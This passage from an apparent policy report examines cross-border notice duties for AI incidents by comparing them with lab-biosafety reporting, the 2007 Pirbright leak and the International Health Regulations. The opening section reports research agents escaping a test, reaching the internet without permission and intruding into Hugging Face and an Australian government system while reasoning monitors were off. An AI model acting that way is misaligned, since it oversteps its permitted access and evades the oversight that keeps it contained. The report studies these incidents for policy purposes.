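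According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the draft bill would require developers to report only a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths, damage of $100 million or a loss of control over a model, and only if these happened outside structured testing. The Hugging Face intrusion began in a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI places the Australian one within its "internal training and evaluation", so the bill might not have required a report of either. The draft was dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, which may explain why the bill fits the case so badly.

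In August, fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all material related to the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Gravestein's *The great misalignment* (2026). CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI as it looked for possible violations of American consumer protection law (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

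These inquiries may well uncover more about what happened, but they do not entitle Australia to take part or to see the results. They also fall under consumer protection law, which concerns whether a company deceived its customers or treated them unfairly. The Commission could clear OpenAI on those grounds without considering how long a foreign government had waited for an email.

### What a duty between states would have changed

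Suppose that OpenAI's laboratory had been a permitted facility, licensed by the United States under an international agreement that Australia had also joined. If the agreement had required states to report only leaks, it would have made no difference, because no weights left the laboratory. The drafters would have to require reports of agent intrusions expressly. They would have good reason to do so, because an intrusion shows that a facility has failed to contain its model, and the next failure might let the weights out.

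Suppose also that the facility had three days after discovering an intrusion to tell the US government, which then had three more to tell the Australian government. These deadlines are only illustrative, as existing AI laws set several different ones. OpenAI had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, so Australia would have heard by 18 August, 23 days sooner than it did but still 60 days after the event.

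Most of the delay would have remained, because a deadline that starts at discovery does not shorten the time before discovery. Only better monitoring could have done that. OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but was not running it on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. The company later concluded that the system's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. One of its teams had also seen agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what this meant. Because a laboratory could otherwise postpone the deadline by not monitoring its models, an agreement could make monitoring a condition of the licence and start the deadline when the facility ought to have noticed.

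Official notice would probably also have travelled faster inside Australia. Services Australia had a security operations centre that worked around the clock, but OpenAI's email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. If each state had to name a contact point that was always staffed, a warning from the US government would have reached people who knew how to respond. A requirement to state in the first line that a model had entered a government system, and when, would also have helped, because OpenAI's message looked much like the tips about software flaws that the inbox was set up to receive.

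A message from the American government would also have offered assurance that no state was behind the intrusion. Hugging Face did not know for five days who had attacked it. A government that discovers an unexplained intruder in its health system may suspect a foreign intelligence service, and one of the reporters in New York asked Albanese whether a state was responsible. In a tense period, that suspicion could do more damage than the intrusion. The licensing state could say that the intruder was a research model, that the facility had shut it down, and that no agency had sent it. Other governments might not believe this without evidence, so the agreement would need to let them ask for the logs or send an independent reviewer.

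The duty would also have let Australia complain to someone other than Altman. If OpenAI had told Washington in August and Washington had not passed the warning on, that failure would have been the American government's own conduct. If OpenAI had hidden the intrusion from its regulator, American responsibility would depend on how the duty was worded. Australia would have to show that American supervision was too lax if the duty was one of due diligence, but the missing notice would be enough to establish responsibility if it was an obligation of result.

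However, sending every warning through two governments could delay it. Officials in Washington might want to check the facts first, or might hold back an embarrassing report for the same reasons a company would. OpenAI reached Hugging Face within a day of making the connection because it could contact the company directly. A sensible rule would require the facility to warn the victim directly while reporting to its own government, and would require that government to send its own notice whether or not the facility had already done so.

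## Laboratory infections and the 2007 escape at Pirbright

Laboratories that handle dangerous germs already have the kind of reporting duty that OpenAI lacked in 2026. In the United States and Canada, a laboratory must tell the government when it exposes a worker to certain germs or lets them escape. Neither country's rule requires the laboratory to warn other states, which would also need to hear about a leaked model. But both systems have run for years, and there are good figures on how many incidents laboratories report and, in Canada, how late they report them.

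### The American and Canadian rules

The United States keeps a list of germs and toxins, called select agents, that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. The list includes anthrax, Ebola and foot-and-mouth virus. The Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run together, requires laboratories to report any theft, loss or release. A loss means the laboratory cannot account for some of its material. A release includes any exposure of a worker, so a needlestick counts even if nobody falls ill and nothing leaves the room.

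The duty to report starts when the laboratory discovers the event. According to the rule's text on CustomsMobile, a laboratory must report a theft or loss immediately by telephone, fax or email. It must name the agent, estimate how much is missing and when it went missing, give the building and room, and list the police agencies it has told or plans to tell. A full form must follow within seven calendar days, and the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* applies the same deadline to releases. The laboratory must report a loss even if it later finds the material. A rule like this would have made OpenAI report its preliminary findings on the Medicare intrusion immediately and fill in the details later.

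In 2024 the program received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of thefts. Eight of the losses resulted from poor record-keeping, and in the ninth the laboratory recovered the missing material. For model weights, the closest equivalent to a loss would be a large outgoing transfer that the facility could not explain.

Only 83 of the 273 release reports came from the 230 laboratories registered to hold select agents. The other 190 came from places such as hospital laboratories, where staff may work on a patient's sample at an open bench and learn only afterwards what was in it. Laboratories gave 945 people medical checks or treatment after releases, and 876 of them worked at unregistered sites. None fell ill. An AI company could also discover a dangerous ability in a model it had never considered hazardous, and a duty that bound only permitted facilities would not cover such a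 case.

The program also reports that no laboratory worker has died from regulated work since it began in 2003. That is a good record, but it leaves out deaths from work the rules don't cover. A University of Chicago scientist died of plague in 2009 after working with a weakened strain that was exempt from the rules.

Canada's system covers many more pathogens. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) describes a law that requires more than a thousand licensed facilities to report incidents "without delay" and then file a follow-up report on causes and remedies. In 2024 the system received 185 reports. Officials confirmed 71 exposures, which affected 132 people and led to one confirmed and two suspected infections. Mistakes and shortcuts contributed to 62% of the exposures.

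Half of the reports of confirmed exposures arrived within five days of the incident, a quarter took nine days or more, and the slowest took 57. This was an improvement on 2016, when the median was 16 days, and on 2018, when one report arrived 2,062 days (more than five and a half years) after the incident. These delays are all counted from the incident, so they include any time before anyone knew that something had gone wrong.

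The number of reports is a poor measure of safety. Canada's rate of confirmed exposures rose from 61.5 per thousand licences in 2023 to 67.5 in 2024, and Tran and colleagues think greater familiarity with the reporting system may explain part of the rise. Private companies held half the licences but reported only six of the 71 exposures, while universities held a fifth and reported 24. Companies may work more safely or may report fewer of their exposures. A regulator of AI laboratories would have the same difficulty judging a facility that never reported anything.

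### Infections that go unrecognised

Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches* notes that few countries require laboratories to report accidents, so a worldwide count has to be assembled from published accounts. For *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023) searched medical journals and incident databases for accounts in English, Chinese and German. Two researchers searched separately and a third checked the data. The team found 94 usable reports of 309 infections, eight of them fatal, and also identified 16 escapes.

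Half of the infections involved a single type of salmonella, and 109 of those came from one American outbreak among students and laboratory staff. Procedural errors caused 69% of all the infections. Most of the escapes infected few people or nobody, but one from a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, in 2019 infected 10,528, reportedly because the plant had used expired disinfectant.

Blacksell and colleagues suspect that their count is "the tip of the iceberg". Reporting is mostly voluntary, and serious cases are more likely to reach a journal. When a disease is already spreading in a city, doctors may also be unable to tell whether a laboratory worker caught it at work. The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infections, which probably reflects differences in publication more than differences in care. In a follow-up, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*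 (2025), Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues found 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. That is more than twice as many for only three more years, so the total evidently depends a good deal on the search method.

Leaked models would pose the same attribution problem. A hospital whose systems fail after a cyberattack may be unable to tell whether the attackers used a stolen research model or one that anybody can download.

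SARS, a severe lung disease, offers a clearer test because the epidemic had ended by July 2003, so any new case needed an explanation. Workers then caught SARS in laboratories in three places within nine months. In Singapore, a student fell ill in late August 2003 after working with a West Nile virus sample that, unknown to him, was contaminated with SARS virus. Tests identified the disease about two weeks later. In December, a military researcher near Taipei caught SARS while cleaning up spilled waste and flew to a conference in Singapore before he had symptoms. After returning, he stayed at home with a fever for several days before going to hospital.

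The Beijing infection was the worst. A student at the national virology institute fell ill in late March 2004, but the authorities did not announce the outbreak until late April. By then she had infected a nurse and her own mother, who died. Blacksell and colleagues list 84 people exposed in the Singapore incident, 74 in the Taiwanese one and 747 in Beijing, where there were 11 cases.

A duty to report an exposure once the laboratory discovers it would have done little in Singapore, because the student did not know he had handled SARS virus. A duty to report any unexplained fever among the staff could have taken effect much sooner. The equivalent duty for a permitted AI facility would be to report warning signs, such as strange network traffic or a login at an odd hour, before anyone has established that weights are missing. This would produce many false alarms, but the American program already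 handles hundreds of reports a year in which nobody gets sick.

### Reporting without blame

The Taiwanese researcher reportedly put off going to hospital because he feared disgracing his institute. Advocates of blame-free reporting argue that staff who expect punishment will hide their mistakes, and that laboratories can learn only from mistakes they know about. *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (Spratt, 2007) credited Britain's good safety record largely to the investigation of past accidents.

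The Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS/CDC Form 3*, on which American laboratories report thefts, losses and releases, warns that violations of the rules can lead to civil or criminal penalties, including prison. In practice, enforcement is mild. In 2024 the program did not suspend or revoke any registrations, and it referred one laboratory to investigators who could seek a fine, over its inventory and records. Given this record, laboratories have little to fear from reporting a needlestick.

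The objection to promising not to blame anyone is that it protects the negligent as well as the unlucky. If reporting a failure gave a laboratory immunity, it could keep saving money on security and report each failure that followed. Anyone harmed would also find it harder to establish who was at fault. Laboratories that are open about small accidents may still neglect large defects. At Pirbright, the British site Spratt investigated, staff logged minor exposures "apparently without recrimination", while the drains outside went unrepaired for years.

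The American aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, unless it involves an accident or a crime. A similar compromise would suit permitted AI facilities. An engineer who promptly reports having copied weights to the wrong server should not be punished for the mistake, because the report may be the only way anyone will find out in time. Managers and officials who knew about a defect and left it alone, as happened with the drains at Pirbright, have a much weaker claim to protection.

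### How the virus got out of Pirbright

Foot-and-mouth disease spreads fast among cattle, sheep and pigs. An epidemic in 2001 had cost Britain about £8 billion, so the country had good reason to guard its stocks of the virus. Only two organisations held licences to work with it, and they shared a site at Pirbright in Surrey. *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (Anderson, 2008), a review commissioned by the prime minister, explained that the arrangements there were complicated.

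| Body | What it was | Its part at Pirbright |
|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council | Public funder of research | Owned the site and employed the institute's staff |
| Institute for Animal Health | Charity and company that did public research | Leased the site and ran the final treatment of waste water |
| Merial Animal Health | Private vaccine maker | Rented part of the site from the institute |
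| Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) | Government department | Licensed and inspected both tenants, and was a customer of both |

On 2 August 2007 a farmer a few kilometres from Pirbright reported sick cattle. Tests confirmed foot-and-mouth disease the next day, and by 4 August scientists had identified a strain that only the two Pirbright laboratories were known to hold in Britain. Neither laboratory had reported an escape. The virus had probably reached the farm around 26 July, about eight days before the authorities learned of the leak from the sick cattle.

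Merial had grown two 6,000-litre batches of the strain in July. It treated the waste with citric acid, which kills most of the virus but not necessarily all. The waste then ran through old underground pipes, partly shared with the institute, to a plant where caustic soda was supposed to kill the rest. Spratt calculated that even if the acid destroyed 99.99% of the virus, the two batches could have put a billion infectious units into the pipe. Defra's inspectors had foreseen that live virus could enter the pipes and treated them as part of the site's highest level of containment.

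A survey for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that the pipes had misaligned joints, tree roots and corrosion, and that a manhole could overflow. Heavy rain on 20 July may have brought the virus to the surface, where builders' lorries were driving. The investigators thought a vehicle had most likely carried it towards the farm. The HSE's chief executive said the site had not adequately controlled the movements of people and vehicles, according to The Scientist's *UK identifies foot and mouth source*.

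Nobody could prove which tenant the virus came from. Its genetic sequence differed from Merial's stock at five positions and from the institute's at six, too small a difference to identify the source. The HSE thought it likely that live virus had entered the drains from Merial. *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (Farmers Weekly, 2007) reports that the HSE also found Merial had met its duty to treat the waste beforehand. Uncertainty about the source would seriously hinder a claim against either tenant, but it would matter much less in a claim against the state, which had licensed both.

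### The dispute over the drains

The institute, Merial, Defra and the research council had been writing to one another about replacing the pipes since 2003. Spratt attributed the slow progress to arguments over the cost, the specification and how much of the pipe Merial was responsible for, and to changing plans for redeveloping the whole site. On 2 August 2004, exactly three years before the farmer reported his sick cattle, Defra reminded Merial by letter that its treated waste might still be contaminated and had to stay contained until the final treatment.

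Merial's site director thought it very likely that live virus was entering the drain, but the institute's safety officer did not know this. The Defra official who regulated the site knew it was likely, but told Anderson that he had trusted the final treatment to kill any remaining virus. Defra accepted what Anderson called a "tacit risk", and nobody formally raised it with the department's senior management. The official's routine inspections, usually one a year, did not include testing any equipment. The maximum fine for breaking the terms of a licence was £5,000, which was unlikely to persuade a licence holder to dig up and repair a drain.

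Defra's several roles probably made this worse. Spratt estimated that it paid for about 65% of the institute's work at Pirbright, so if its regulator had insisted on new pipes, Defra might have had to pay much of the bill. Spratt wrote only that the arrangement "could be perceived as a conflict of interest", but he recommended that an independent body such as the HSE take over the inspections, and the HSE did. Anderson thought the regulator had done his best with limited resources and blamed the system as a whole.

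A government could easily end up in the same position with hazardous AI models. It might commission a deceptive model from a private laboratory, license the laboratory to keep the model, and then have to decide whether to shut down its own project because the laboratory had postponed a security upgrade.

Later events suggest that the defect was fixable. The government required Merial to improve the drains before restarting, and renewed its licence on 6 November. Thirteen days later a faulty valve at Merial again released live virus into the drainage system. This time the improved drains contained it, even though communication between Merial and the institute was still poor. The institute had not been told that Merial was producing vaccine again, despite the new licence's requirement that the two share information.

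### Notice, trade and the farmers' losses

Britain had to notify the European Commission and the World Organisation for Animal Health, then known as the OIE, within 24 hours of confirming the disease. That duty arose because cattle were infected, and would have been the same if the virus had arrived in imported meat. Britain also disclosed the probable source quickly. By 7 August, a preliminary HSE report had found a "strong probability" that the virus came from the site, according to CIDRAP News' *Lab leak likely caused UK foot-and-mouth outbreak* (2007). The Soviet Union, by contrast, denied for more than a decade that anthrax had escaped from its plant at Sverdlovsk.

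The European Union banned exports of British livestock and meat on 6 August. Its veterinary committee examined Britain's evidence on 23 August and relaxed the ban for animals from outside the affected area. On 8 September Britain's chief veterinary officer declared the outbreak over, but four days later tests confirmed the disease on a third farm, and it eventually reached eight. After the premature declaration, the EU wanted large-scale blood tests before it would accept that the virus was gone. It lifted the last restrictions on 31 December, and the OIE restored Britain's disease-free status on 22 February 2008.

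The delay in reopening trade gives states a reason to keep quiet about an escape, since the disease triggered the ban whether or not Britain was at fault. Britain could hardly have hidden sick cattle from its own farmers, vets and newspapers. But a government whose permitted facility lost a copy of a model might be the only one that knew about the loss, and it could expect other states to demand that the facility close.

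Defra put its own costs at £47 million and those of the livestock industry at £100 million. It did not estimate the effect on the wider economy. An earlier model for Defra had predicted an average cost of £20 million for a small outbreak on six farms, though that figure may cover different costs. Most of the industry's loss must have come from restrictions on healthy animals, because so few farms had the disease. Scottish and Welsh sheep farmers, hundreds of kilometres from some of the infected herds, could not bring their lambs down from the hills to market. Governments in England, Scotland and Wales paid for aid packages that autumn.

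Farmers also sued the institute, Merial and Defra. In *D Pride & Partners v Institute for Animal Health* (2009), the High Court dismissed the claims of farmers whose animals had never caught the disease but who had lost money because they could not move or sell them. English negligence law does not generally compensate financial loss unless it follows from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property, so the court did not need to decide who had neglected the drains. A group of auctioneers had lost under the same rule in 1965, after an earlier outbreak near Pirbright closed the cattle markets where they worked.

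This result suggests that national courts may not provide compensation for much of the damage from a leaked model. Much of the cost would probably resemble the sheep farmers' losses. Banks would take systems offline and hospitals would cancel operations while they installed patches, even if no attacker reached them. Unless an agreement expressly covered the cost of precautions, the victims could receive only the aid their own governments chose to pay.

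### Could Britain have called it an accident?

The virus did not spread abroad, so no other state had to ask whether Britain was responsible. If a lorry had carried it to a French farm, France could have argued that Britain had breached a 2003 EU directive, which obliged member states to hold laboratories with live foot-and-mouth virus to minimum biosecurity standards.

The escape was an accident in the everyday sense, and the official reviews sometimes call it one, but this would help Britain legally only if the state had broken no obligation, which would have been hard to maintain. Defra's regulator was part of the state under Article 4 of the 2001 Articles, so what he knew and failed to do would count against Britain even if his superiors had heard nothing about it. It would matter little whether the institute was public or private. The heavy rain would also be a poor excuse, because the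 treatment plant stood in a flood-prone part of the site.

Britain would have had some real arguments, because an official could honestly have believed that the danger was small. Britain knew that the pipes were old and probably contained live virus, but the survey that found the defects came only after the outbreak. Spratt accepted that the faults would not have been a major concern in an ordinary drain. The pipes had probably leaked for months or years without infecting any animals, and the final treatment plant had worked without problems.

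These arguments might excuse the official personally, but they are less convincing as a defence of the state. Defra had itself classed the pipes as containment, so it could hardly judge them by the standard of an ordinary drain. It could have ordered a survey at any time after 2003, and the improvements made after the outbreak took about three months. Farmers Weekly's *Poor facilities at Pirbright to blame for foot and mouth outbreak* quotes Anderson's verdict that it was "an avoidable event that should never have happened". A tribunal would probably have found a lack of due diligence if France could show that the virus had come through the drains.

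Spratt considered the drains the most likely route but had no experimental proof, and thought the cause might never be established. Britain could therefore have conceded every fault in its supervision and still disputed that those faults had harmed any French cattle. If the treaty had made maintaining the drains a separate duty, France could at least have established a breach without tracing the virus. But it would still have had to prove how the virus reached the herd before it could recover the herd's value.

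## Disease notification under the International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations already require governments to warn one another when a dangerous human disease appears on their territory. They must do so through the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, usually within about three days. According to WHO's *International Health Regulations*, the rules legally bind 196 countries. The duty is the same whether the disease came from an animal, a laboratory or an attacker, so a state can report an outbreak before anyone knows who was at fault.

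### The two deadlines

The treaty text in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) requires local health workers to report unusual illness or death immediately and regional officials to pass urgent reports to the national authorities, who must be able to assess them within 48 hours. If the national authorities conclude that the event may be an international emergency, they have 24 hours from that assessment to notify WHO through a national focal point, an office that must be reachable at all times.

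The 24-hour limit is the stricter of the two. The 48-hour limit appears in a list of capacities that each state must build, so a state with enough trained staff could argue that it had complied even if it was slow once. The 24 hours begin only when the assessment ends, so an official could delay the notice without missing that deadline by keeping the assessment open for two weeks.

After the first notice, the state must keep sending the WHO what it knows, including case numbers, laboratory results and the source of the risk. Unless the state agrees, the WHO generally does not share this information with other governments until it meets certain conditions, such as declaring an emergency, confirming that the disease is spreading internationally, or seeing evidence that containment is unlikely to work. A government can therefore ask for help early without immediately alarming its trading partners,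 though they may learn of the disease later than they would like.

### The four questions of Annex 2

Annex 2 of the Regulations sets out which events a state must report. A single case of smallpox, polio from a wild virus, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza is always notifiable. SARS infections like those in the Singapore, Taipei and Beijing laboratories would now go straight to the WHO. For anything else of possible international concern, officials answer four questions:

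1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

A state must notify if it answers yes to at least two of the questions. It must always apply them to some diseases, including cholera, Ebola and pneumonic plague, because these diseases have spread quickly across borders before.

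Annex 2 also gives examples to guide the answers. One reason to answer yes to the fourth question is that foreign officials or international media have asked for more information, so press inquiries can help make an outbreak notifiable. The question is odd because it gives a state more reason to notify other countries when they are likely to close their borders.

Suppose a laboratory in a capital city keeps Nipah virus, which can cause fatal brain inflammation and has never occurred naturally in that country. Nipah is on neither list, so officials have to work through the questions. The table compares a case in which a technician catches the virus with one in which a vial goes missing and nobody is ill.

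| Question | A technician has Nipah | A vial is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | Yes, because the virus kills many of the people it infects | Arguably, because a significant risk can count before anyone is ill |
| Unusual or unexpected? | Yes, because the country has never had a case | Probably, because a laboratory is an unusual source |
| Risk of international spread? | Depends on the technician's contacts and travel | Unknown |
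| Risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Likely once the news is out | Low while nobody outside knows |
| Result | Notify within 24 hours of the assessment | Depends on how officials answer the first two questions |

The Regulations cover the missing vial, since they define an event to include "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease". A cautious government would report it, but a less cautious one could answer no to the first question by calling the loss a probable counting error, which is what most of the losses reported by American laboratories in 2024 turned out to be. Nobody outside the government reviews that answer at the time. If officials have too little information to decide, Article 8 says only that the state "should" keep the WHO advised and consult it.

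### Notice whatever the cause

The Regulations define disease "irrespective of origin or source". Article 7 requires a state with evidence of an unexpected or unusual event, whatever its origin, to give the WHO all relevant public health information. The WHO's regional office for the Americas lists chemical, biological and radionuclear events, as well as events of unknown cause (PAHO, 2023). The same deadlines apply to natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks.

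Reporting an outbreak before its cause is known saves time, since investigators may need months to find the cause and sometimes never do. At Pirbright, investigators suspected the site within days but could not prove which tenant had released the virus. A health ministry can also report a cluster of patients near a laboratory without admitting fault or taking a position on where they caught the disease.

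A state that knows the germ came from a laboratory cannot leave out its origin, because the state's later reports must include the source of the risk where possible. But it could dispute how much detail counts as public health information, particularly if the police were investigating a theft. The Regulations require states to report the health measures they take, but the definition of "health measure" excludes law enforcement and security measures.

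The duty to notify is also separate from any duty to prevent the outbreak. A state that notifies a week late breaches the Regulations even if its laboratories are excellent. If it reports on time, it complies with this part of them even if a laboratory has a leaking drain, and any claim about the drain would have to rest on another rule. This separation would be useful for model weights because a government could report a leak in the first few days without deciding whether its own inspectors had been careless.

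### Reports from outsiders

Under Article 9, the WHO may consider reports from anyone, including doctors, newspapers and ProMED-mail, an online bulletin on outbreaks, without waiting for a government to come forward. Before acting on a report, it must ask the state concerned to verify it. Under Article 10, the state has 24 hours to acknowledge the request and provide the information it has. States must also, as far as practicable, tell the WHO about evidence of a risk in another country, such as an infected traveller, within 24 hours of receiving it.

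The WHO must offer to help the state assess the danger. It can propose sending experts, but needs the state's consent to send them. If the state declines the offer, the WHO should tell other governments what it knows when the risk is large enough to justify this.

These powers give a government less reason to conceal an outbreak, because sick people are hard to hide and the government has to assume that someone will report them. Outsiders would have much less to report after the theft of a model, so the first notice would depend more heavily on the licensing state.

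### How quickly states report

Many states seem to report outbreaks reasonably fast once they detect them. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* examined outbreaks from 2017 to 2019. The median time to notification was three days in low-income countries and two in the others, about what the two deadlines allow together. A quarter of the outbreaks took eight days or more to be notified. Detection was slower, with medians of nine and eight days. The notification times are apparently counted from detection, since they could hardly be shorter than the detection times otherwise. Most of the delay came before detection, as it did with OpenAI's agents.

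Those figures probably make the states' reporting look better than it was. Dates were often missing, so the researchers could calculate a notification time for only 232 of 296 outbreaks, and a sample of reported outbreaks excludes any that stayed hidden.

Unofficial channels have often reported outbreaks sooner than the WHO. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* compared 322 reports published between 2003 and July 2009 and found that ProMED-mail was about four days ahead of the WHO on average, though it was 54 days ahead in one case and 37 days behind in another. The gap is only an indirect measure of how governments behave, because the WHO may have spent some of that time checking reports. Much of the period also came before the present Regulations took effect in June 2007.

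Replies to verification requests are a better test, since the WHO knows exactly when it sent each request. In WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), the Director-General acknowledged continuing delays in both notices and replies during 2023. *WHA79 Documents reveal fragmented nature of the WHO’s Work in Health Emergencies* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), published by the advocacy organisation Third World Network, reports that the WHO sent 255 requests in 2025 and that states answered 61% of them within 24 hours. Ramakrishnan complained that the WHO did not explain what had happened to the other hundred or so. To meet the deadline, a state needs only to acknowledge the request and send whatever information it already has, so 61% is a poor result.

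### Wuhan in December 2019

The best-known dispute about late reporting concerns the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 27 December 2019 a hospital in Wuhan told the district health authorities about several cases of unexplained pneumonia. On 30 December the city's health commission circulated internal notices, which leaked online the same day, and on 31 December it announced 27 cases. The WHO learned of the outbreak from the commission's website and from ProMED-mail. It asked China to verify the reports on 1 January 2020, and China sent details of 44 cases on 3 January.

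China maintains that it reported promptly, and it has an argument that its first notice was on time. If the national authorities learned of the cluster on 30 or 31 December, the 48 hours for assessment and the 24 hours for notification would together have run out on 2 or 3 January. The argument is weaker if the count begins with the hospital's report on 27 December. Wuhan's officials were organs of the state under the 2001 Articles, and local and regional officials are supposed to pass urgent reports upwards immediately. China also seems to have missed the 24-hour limit for providing the information the WHO requested, though only by about a day.

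The stronger complaint is about how China shared information in the weeks that followed. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus in the first days of January, but nobody published its genome until 11 January, when a team in Shanghai did so without official permission. China did not publicly confirm until 20 January that the virus was passing between people. If officials had good evidence of this earlier, they broke the duty to keep sending the WHO timely and accurate information. Outsiders have found it hard to establish what officials knew and when.

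The WHO was in a poor position to press China for more data, because open criticism might have ended the cooperation it still had. In January 2020 its leaders publicly praised China's openness, but leaked recordings later showed WHO officials complaining among themselves about how little data they were getting.

An independent panel that reviewed the COVID-19 response for the WHO concluded in 2021 that Chinese authorities could have acted more forcefully in January 2020. It also thought that the WHO could have declared an emergency sooner and that the alert system was too slow for a fast-moving virus. No country appears to have brought a formal claim against China under the Regulations.

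### The travel bans after Omicron

South Africa faced travel restrictions after quickly reporting a new variant of the COVID-19 virus. On 24 November 2021 it told the WHO about the heavily mutated variant, soon named Omicron. Within two days Britain, the European Union and the United States had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa. The American restrictions covered eight countries and lasted from 29 November to 31 December. South Africa's foreign ministry compared the bans to punishing the country for its skill at genetic sequencing.

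Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples from 19 and 23 November, so the variant had reached Europe before South Africa reported it. The travel bans applied to countries near the laboratories that had tested for it, so travellers could still carry it from places where nobody had yet tested for it.

Article 43 lets a state go further than the WHO recommends, but the state's measures must not restrict travel more than reasonably available alternatives would. Testing and quarantine for all arrivals were obvious alternatives to the Omicron travel bans. In defence of the bans, nobody knew at first how severe Omicron was or how well vaccines worked against it, and Article 43 allows governments to act on the available information when scientific evidence is insufficient. That argument was reasonable for the first few days but much weaker once the variant was spreading locally in the countries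 that had imposed the bans.

South Africa had little chance to test these arguments. A state that significantly interferes with travel must explain its reasons to the WHO within 48 hours, unless the WHO has recommended the measure. The WHO can ask the state imposing the measure to reconsider, and the affected state can ask for consultations. The Regulations give nobody the power to lift a ban or order compensation for cancelled flights and empty hotels.

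### Why silence carries no penalty

The Regulations are weakly enforced against states that fail to notify. The WHO cannot fine them, and states in a dispute must first try to settle it between themselves. If that fails, they can agree to refer it to the Director-General. Arbitration is compulsory only between states that have both accepted it in advance.

A late notice is a breach, so an injured state could claim reparation under the 2001 Articles. But to recover money, it would have to show how it would have used the extra days and how much illness that would have prevented. It might also hesitate to set a precedent, because the next outbreak could begin on its own territory.

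Some of this leniency is deliberate. A government that has already missed the deadline may hide an outbreak for longer if admitting it brings a heavy penalty, and the WHO relies on governments for samples and access to patients. But the Regulations also do little to protect governments that report on time. A health minister who reports a suspicious cluster is likely to face travel bans immediately, while one who waits may never be found out. Protecting governments that report promptly would probably change that minister's decision more than a fine that few governments would try to collect.

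### The 2024 amendments

The WHO's member states adopted a set of amendments on 1 June 2024. The most prominent created a new category, the "pandemic emergency", for the most serious outbreaks of communicable disease. Three smaller changes bear more directly on notice:

- Annex 2 now expressly mentions clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause, which describes Wuhan in December 2019.
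- States "should" consult the WHO about events they cannot yet assess, where the old text said "may".
- The WHO "should" tell other governments about a serious risk when a state declines its help, where it previously had a free choice.

The amendments also set up a committee of states to support implementation, but it must work in a "non-punitive" manner. They kept the 24-hour deadlines and added no penalty for missing them. A state facing travel restrictions can now ask the Director-General to facilitate consultations, which is the main improvement in its position.

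Amendments to the Regulations bind every state that does not reject them in time, without the need for ratification. The 2024 changes took effect on 19 September 2025, and WHO lists 182 of the 196 parties as bound by them. Ramakrishnan counts 11 rejections. The other three states are probably among the four that had until March 2026 to decide because they had refused an earlier set of amendments in 2022. WHO named those four as Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia.

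New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025) reports that the United States rejected the amendments to the Regulations on 18 July 2025. The deadline was the next day. Italy and Israel also rejected the amendments. A state that rejects them must still notify, because the older text, which has the same 24-hour limit, continues to apply to it. The United States then left the WHO in January 2026, which makes its position under the older text uncertain.

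Governments still respond to outbreaks by restricting travel. On 17 May 2026 the WHO declared an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo an international emergency, and several governments then introduced health screening or travel restrictions (Arab News, *Countries tighten travel rules as Ebola risk rises*, 2026). By mid-November the country had reported more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths (WHO, 2026). The danger was real, and screening travellers is much milder than closing a border. But a government that objected to the stricter measures could not have made other countries lift them.

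## The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak and declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention

South Africa suffered for reporting a variant that was not its fault, and a government has much more to lose by admitting a leak from a weapons programme it had promised not to have. In April 1979, anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat for more than a decade. The Biological Weapons Convention, which had been in force for four years, banned such programmes but did not require states to report leaks. Its members have since agreed to exchange information about their laboratories every year. These declarations come too late to warn anyone of a leak, but they are a useful starting point for a register of permitted AI facilities.

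### The outbreak and the official story

People usually get anthrax through the skin, from infected animals. Catching it by eating infected meat or breathing in spores is rarer and more often fatal. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) dates the first illness in the city to 4 April. Tests confirmed anthrax on 11 April, and at least 21 people had died by the end of that day.

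Officials warned the public about uninspected meat and burned any they found at road checkpoints, while police shot stray dogs. Medical teams gave antibiotics to patients' households, and from mid-April clinics offered vaccination to 59,000 people. Fire crews also washed buildings and trees in the worst-hit district, which is harder to explain if the source was contaminated meat. The KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated the hospital records.

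News of the outbreak reached the Western press in early 1980. On 18 March, during the Convention's first review conference in Geneva, the US State Department said publicly that a lethal biological agent might have caused the outbreak. The Soviet government replied that people had eaten contaminated meat. In 1988 two Soviet physicians brought detailed figures to the United States. They reported 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 affecting the skin, and 64 deaths, all among the intestinal cases.

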